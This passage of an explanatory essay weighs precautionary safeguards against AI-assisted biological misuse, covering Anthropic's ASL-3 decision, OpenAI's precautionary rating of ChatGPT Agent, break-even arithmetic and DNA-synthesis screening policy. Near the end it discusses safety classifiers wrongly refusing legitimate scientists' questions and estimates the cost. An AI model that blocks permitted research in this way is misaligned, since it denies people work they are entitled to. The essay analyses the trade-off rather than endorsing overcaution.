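Companies also have reasons to play down danger, since they want customers to trust their products and governments to leave them alone. In a post reproduced in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that many executives choose their words "to sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Mary Phuong, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has invited people to be suspicious of her because the company pays her. That reason for suspicion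 applies equally to reassurances from company employees.

Motive matters most when outsiders cannot see the evidence. In November 2026, after four of its researchers had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, METR reported that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic redacted the most important data, which a co-founder called proprietary and useful to competitors. METR also needs Anthropic's permission for access. Readers therefore have to decide how far to trust both organisations, and it is fair to consider each one's incentives.

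Heidy Khlaaf, who co-wrote the AI Now paper and used to be a safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be falsifiable: "You need to be able to prove or disprove them." Predictions of extinction within a decade do badly by that standard, because a decisive test would come too late to be useful. Many claims about misuse are easier to test. The maintainers of a program can confirm a flaw that Claude Mythos Preview found, whatever Anthropic hoped to gain by announcing it. Active Site's laboratory trial was partly funded by an industry body, yet its main result did not support the expectation that chatbots would help novices a great deal. Other researchers can debate what that result means without first establishing the funders' motives.

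## What should be done while the evidence is thin?

The first developers to turn on stronger protections against biological misuse did so before anyone had finished a large laboratory trial. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, which added classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and more than 100 security controls, mainly to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic's policy required this level for any model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education to make or use such weapons. In *Activating ASL3 Protections*, Anthropic acknowledged that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 was such a model. Opus 4 had done clearly better than an earlier model on some related tests, and Anthropic later explained that it "could no longer confidently rule out" that kind of help.

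OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT Agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks online. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* concedes that the company lacked "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The company treated the model as High in biology anyway, as "a precautionary approach". One OpenAI employee, quoted in Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT Agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025), said that releasing it without such protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". OpenAI's *GPT-5* system card repeats the reasoning almost word for word.

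### Can any model pass?

One objection is that no evidence can satisfy this standard. An experiment can show that a chatbot's help is probably smaller than some amount, but not that it is zero. A company that only has to say it cannot rule out a danger can therefore warn about it at any time. It can also stay quiet, because it chooses the tests and decides which scores are worrying. Outsiders have trouble checking the protections too. *ChatGPT Agent*, a critical review of the launch, calls OpenAI's security standard so vague that a claim to have met it is "basically unfalsifiable from the outside".

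At least one model did pass. Anthropic considered the same step for its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and decided the stronger protections were unnecessary. This is some evidence that the company was not simply looking for an excuse, though Anthropic designed and graded the test itself.

The standard also becomes testable once somebody states how much help would matter. Active Site's trial could not rule out a doubling of novices' success. By a rough calculation, if chatbots made no difference, a trial would need about 1,000 people to have a good chance of ruling out a doubling. At Active Site's cost per person, that trial would cost about $12 million. A company could announce in advance that it will strengthen its safeguards unless a trial rules out a doubling, and critics could then hold it to that commitment.

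### The case for acting early

The main reply to the objection is that safeguards take months to build, so a company that waits for proof of danger will have none ready when the proof arrives. In its longer report on the decision, Anthropic wrote that it wanted the protections ready before they might be required, and that it expected to have to improve them repeatedly. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, praised OpenAI for acting without definitive evidence and recommended that other developers do the same.

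This is a better argument for building safeguards early than for switching them on early. A company could finish its classifiers and leave them off, but it would learn much less about them, since real users reveal weaknesses and wrongly blocked questions that internal tests miss. Anthropic also said it might remove or adjust the protections if Opus 4 turned out not to need them. By 2026, however, its policy promised to keep them.

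The first *International AI Safety Report*, published in January 2025, calls this problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act on thin evidence may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if they wait for strong evidence, they may be unprepared when the harm comes. The 2026 edition reports that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. People who cite this as a finding that the models do help novices are misreading it.

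### A break-even calculation

One way to decide without proof is to ask how likely a disaster would have to be for a precaution to be worth its cost. Suppose that safeguards cost *C* a year and avert a share *r* of the risk of a disaster that would cost *D*. They pay for themselves when the disaster's yearly probability is higher than

*C* / (*r* × *D*)

If safeguards cost $1 billion a year and avert 20% of the risk of a $1 trillion disaster, they break even if the disaster would otherwise have a 0.5% chance of happening each year. These figures are invented, and changing them can change the result substantially.

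| Change to the example | Safeguards pay above a yearly probability of |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5% |
| Safeguards cost $5 billion a year | 2.5% |
| Safeguards avert 5% of the risk | 2% |
| Safeguards avert 50% of the risk | 0.2% |
| Disaster costs $100 billion | 5% |
| Disaster costs $10 trillion | 0.05% |

We can also use the example to estimate the cost of waiting. If new evidence showed that the yearly probability was 2%, and safeguards took six months to build, the expected loss during those six months would be $2 billion, twice the safeguards' yearly cost. But if an equally capable open-weight model appeared halfway through each year and attackers switched to it, the safeguards would avert only half as much loss, and the break-even probability would double to 1%.

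Expert forecasts fall on both sides of these figures. The middle half of those that Parry and colleagues collected ran from 0.005% to 1% a year. The safeguards in the example, which cost $1 billion a year, would save $10 million a year at the lower forecast and $2 billion at the higher one. Both savings figures are too high, because the forecasts include outbreaks in which AI plays no part.

Critics object that sums like these look more precise than the guesses that went into them. In November 2026, two long-standing sceptics of environmental doom argued in Breakthrough Journal that people should examine how a catastrophe could actually happen and question the "assumptions and mathematics" behind seemingly exact estimates of its likelihood. They accept that criminals and governments could do terrible damage with AI, but expect the remedies to be less sweeping than either the alarmed or the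 dismissive suppose.

The arithmetic supports their complaint about precision. If the cost, the effectiveness and the damage could each be off by a factor of three in either direction, the break-even probability could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 13.5%, a range too wide to settle an argument between reasonable people.

But a company that releases a model without safeguards is acting as if the risk were below the break-even point, even if it never estimates that risk. The calculation is most useful for showing which guess matters and how much it would be worth paying to replace that guess with a measurement. In the example, a $12 million trial would pay for itself if it had just over a 1% chance of correctly showing that a year's safeguards were unnecessary.

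### Protection that doesn't depend on the model

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argued that safety is not a property of a model, recommend resilience as an alternative to restricting models. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society over decades, and proposes resilience as "the overarching approach to catastrophic risks". Resilience here means society's capacity to prevent harm, limit it and recover from it. Against biological attack, it would include checks on orders for synthetic DNA, early detection of outbreaks, and vaccines. These measures work whether an attacker learned from a chatbot, an open-weight model or a textbook.

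Many of these measures also help against natural disease, which makes them easier to justify than safeguards on models. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the yearly chance of a $1 trillion natural pandemic is 2%, that the chance of an equally costly AI-assisted attack is 0.5%, and that a vaccine programme would cut the damage from either by a fifth. The programme would save $5 billion a year in expectation, and $4 billion even if AI posed no danger. People who disagree about whether the warnings are hype can therefore support the same programme.

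The essay is less convincing on how much time there is. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread slowly into high-stakes work, partly because regulators such as the US Food and Drug Administration demand evidence of safety, and partly because organisations take years to change how they operate. Neither would slow down a lone attacker, who needs nobody's approval. Some of their other reasons would apply to an attacker too: they argue that much knowledge is tacit, that AI systems often work in demonstrations but fail in practice, and that test results exaggerate what AI can do outside the test. For example, GPT-4 reportedly scored among the top 10% of candidates on the bar exam, but this revealed little about its ability to practise law.

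### Checking orders for DNA

Laboratories often buy synthetic DNA from specialist companies. To screen an order, the company compares it with sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins, and checks who the customer is and what the material is for. For years most of this screening was voluntary. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* (Gammack), a member of the industry explains that this was fragile because screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means turning a customer away, so a supplier that skips it can win the business.

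The US government has tried to fix this twice. In April 2024 the White House set out rules for anyone receiving federal money for life-science research, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US agency for emergency preparedness. In May 2025 an executive order required agencies to revise or replace those rules. The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.

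NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that the policy requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must verify their customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA and RNA) and keep records for at least eight years. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will set the standards and test the screening systems by trying to defeat them, so suppliers can no longer just declare that they comply. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

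The independent testing and the penalties separate this policy from theater. Its weakness is that it applies only to federally funded purchases. The warnings usually describe a novice working alone with a chatbot, who is unlikely to have a federal grant. His orders would be screened only if his supplier chose to screen everybody. NTI thinks suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may do so, but those that sell only to private customers have little reason to. A later administration could also withdraw the policy, and NIST may not get the funding it needs to carry out its duties.

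*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Science, relays three American experts' reactions to new US rules on synthetic DNA. Drew Endy of Stanford considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt thought the policy would make misuse harder, but found some key terms vague and hoped companies would extend screening to all their customers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the policy applies only to newly sold benchtop machines and leaves open other routes to a dangerous pathogen. She considers screening necessary but one measure among many, and wants more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

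Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private customers. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI and leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA signed an open letter calling for compulsory screening, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI, a think tank, helped organise the letter. Compulsory screening would protect people against every AI developer's models, including those of developers that did not sign. A cynic could object that the AI companies are asking another industry to bear the cost, but leaders of that industry signed too.

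National rules will leave gaps abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) discusses parallel efforts in Britain, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers may adopt screening to sell to American customers. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) gives the 2030 targets of Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder. Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Because the remaining suppliers would still be a problem, it also wants outsiders to be unable to tell which companies might let an order through.

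### The British laboratory

The British government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab in October 2026. In the official text, reprinted in The St Kitts Nevis Observer's *Great Britain*, the government promises £100 million for an independent nonprofit that will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and develop vaccines and treatments faster. OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing power and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits and technical support. None of the lab's first projects involves restricting access to AI.

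Most of the companies' contribution is in their own product. A credit worth £1 to a customer costs the company less than £1 to supply, so the value of the gift is hard to judge. The companies also gain the government's goodwill. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) quotes praise for the plan from Matt Clifford, who leads Anthropic's international affairs and was previously the prime minister's adviser on AI. The laboratory could still be useful, but these interests are a good reason to judge it by what it delivers. That will take time, because details of its work have yet to emerge, according to Eastern Eye's *UK to spend £100m on AI biosecurity lab amid rising threat concerns*.

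Britain has committed more money to defences that don't rely on AI companies. The UK government's *Network of National Biosecurity Centres* describes a £1 billion investment in centres meant to deal with deliberate, accidental and natural outbreaks. A separate £65 million, announced with the laboratory, will pay for biological surveillance and medical countermeasures.

### Does resilience make safeguards unnecessary?

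Good defences outside the model weaken the case for safeguards on it. In the break-even example, if the yearly probability of disaster is 0.8%, safeguards that avert 20% of the risk would save $1.6 billion, more than their $1 billion cost. If compulsory DNA screening halved that probability, the same safeguards would save only $0.8 billion, less than they cost. Sceptics who want fewer restrictions on AI therefore have a practical reason to campaign for screening.

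But most of these defences do not exist yet. The American screening rules take full effect in October 2027 and leave out private customers, while Sentinel Bio's targets are for 2030. Replacing one set of federal rules with another took 18 months, which is longer than the estimated lag between the best closed and open models. Safeguards therefore cannot cover the whole period before the other defences are ready, but they can reduce the risk from each year's newest models until then.

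Model safeguards also guard against different failures than screening and vaccines do. Screening can't stop an attacker from using material he already has, and vaccines limit an epidemic without preventing it. Safeguards on a model may make an attacker give up before he orders anything, but they fail if he doesn't need the model. For the next few years, the sensible course is to keep safeguards on the most capable closed models while building the other defences. The safeguards should be reviewed as those defences improve, because a company that never relaxes a precaution, whatever happens to the risk, isn't weighing the precaution's benefits against its drawbacks.

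### What false alarms cost

The $1 billion in the example may leave out costs to other people. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that its new classifiers might sometimes block legitimate questions. Suppose that wrong refusals take two hours a month from each of 100,000 biologists, whose time is worth $50 an hour. That would add $120 million a year and raise the break-even probability only slightly, from 0.5% to 0.56%. A refusal that delayed a vaccine could do far more harm, and probably nobody would trace the delay to the refusal. Giving vetted scientists access reduces this harm, although the vetting takes work.

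Precaution restricts open-weight models more than closed ones. Anthropic can loosen or tighten its classifiers the day after it learns that they were too strict or too lax. The developer of an open-weight model cannot recall it, so "cannot rule out" becomes a reason not to release it at all. Because no test can exclude every danger, that standard could keep such models from researchers indefinitely. A rule for open models needs a stated limit on the help they may give and a deadline for deciding whether a model exceeds it.

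Repeated warnings can also lose their force. At a yearly probability of 0.5%, a disaster would occur once in 200 years on average, so a sensible precaution would look like a false alarm in almost every year. People who see only the quiet years may conclude that the experts were lying. Press coverage makes this more likely when it leaves out the qualifications. Fortune ran a headline saying that ChatGPT Agent could aid the development of bioweapons, but reported in the article that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice.

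Companies could protect their credibility by publicising their reassuring results as prominently as their alarming ones. Anthropic's decision that Claude Sonnet 3.7 did not need the stronger protections attracted much less attention than its decision to use them for Claude Opus 4. If a company regularly announced which dangers it had looked for and not found, and what result would lead it to withdraw a warning, the public would have more reason to take its warnings seriously.
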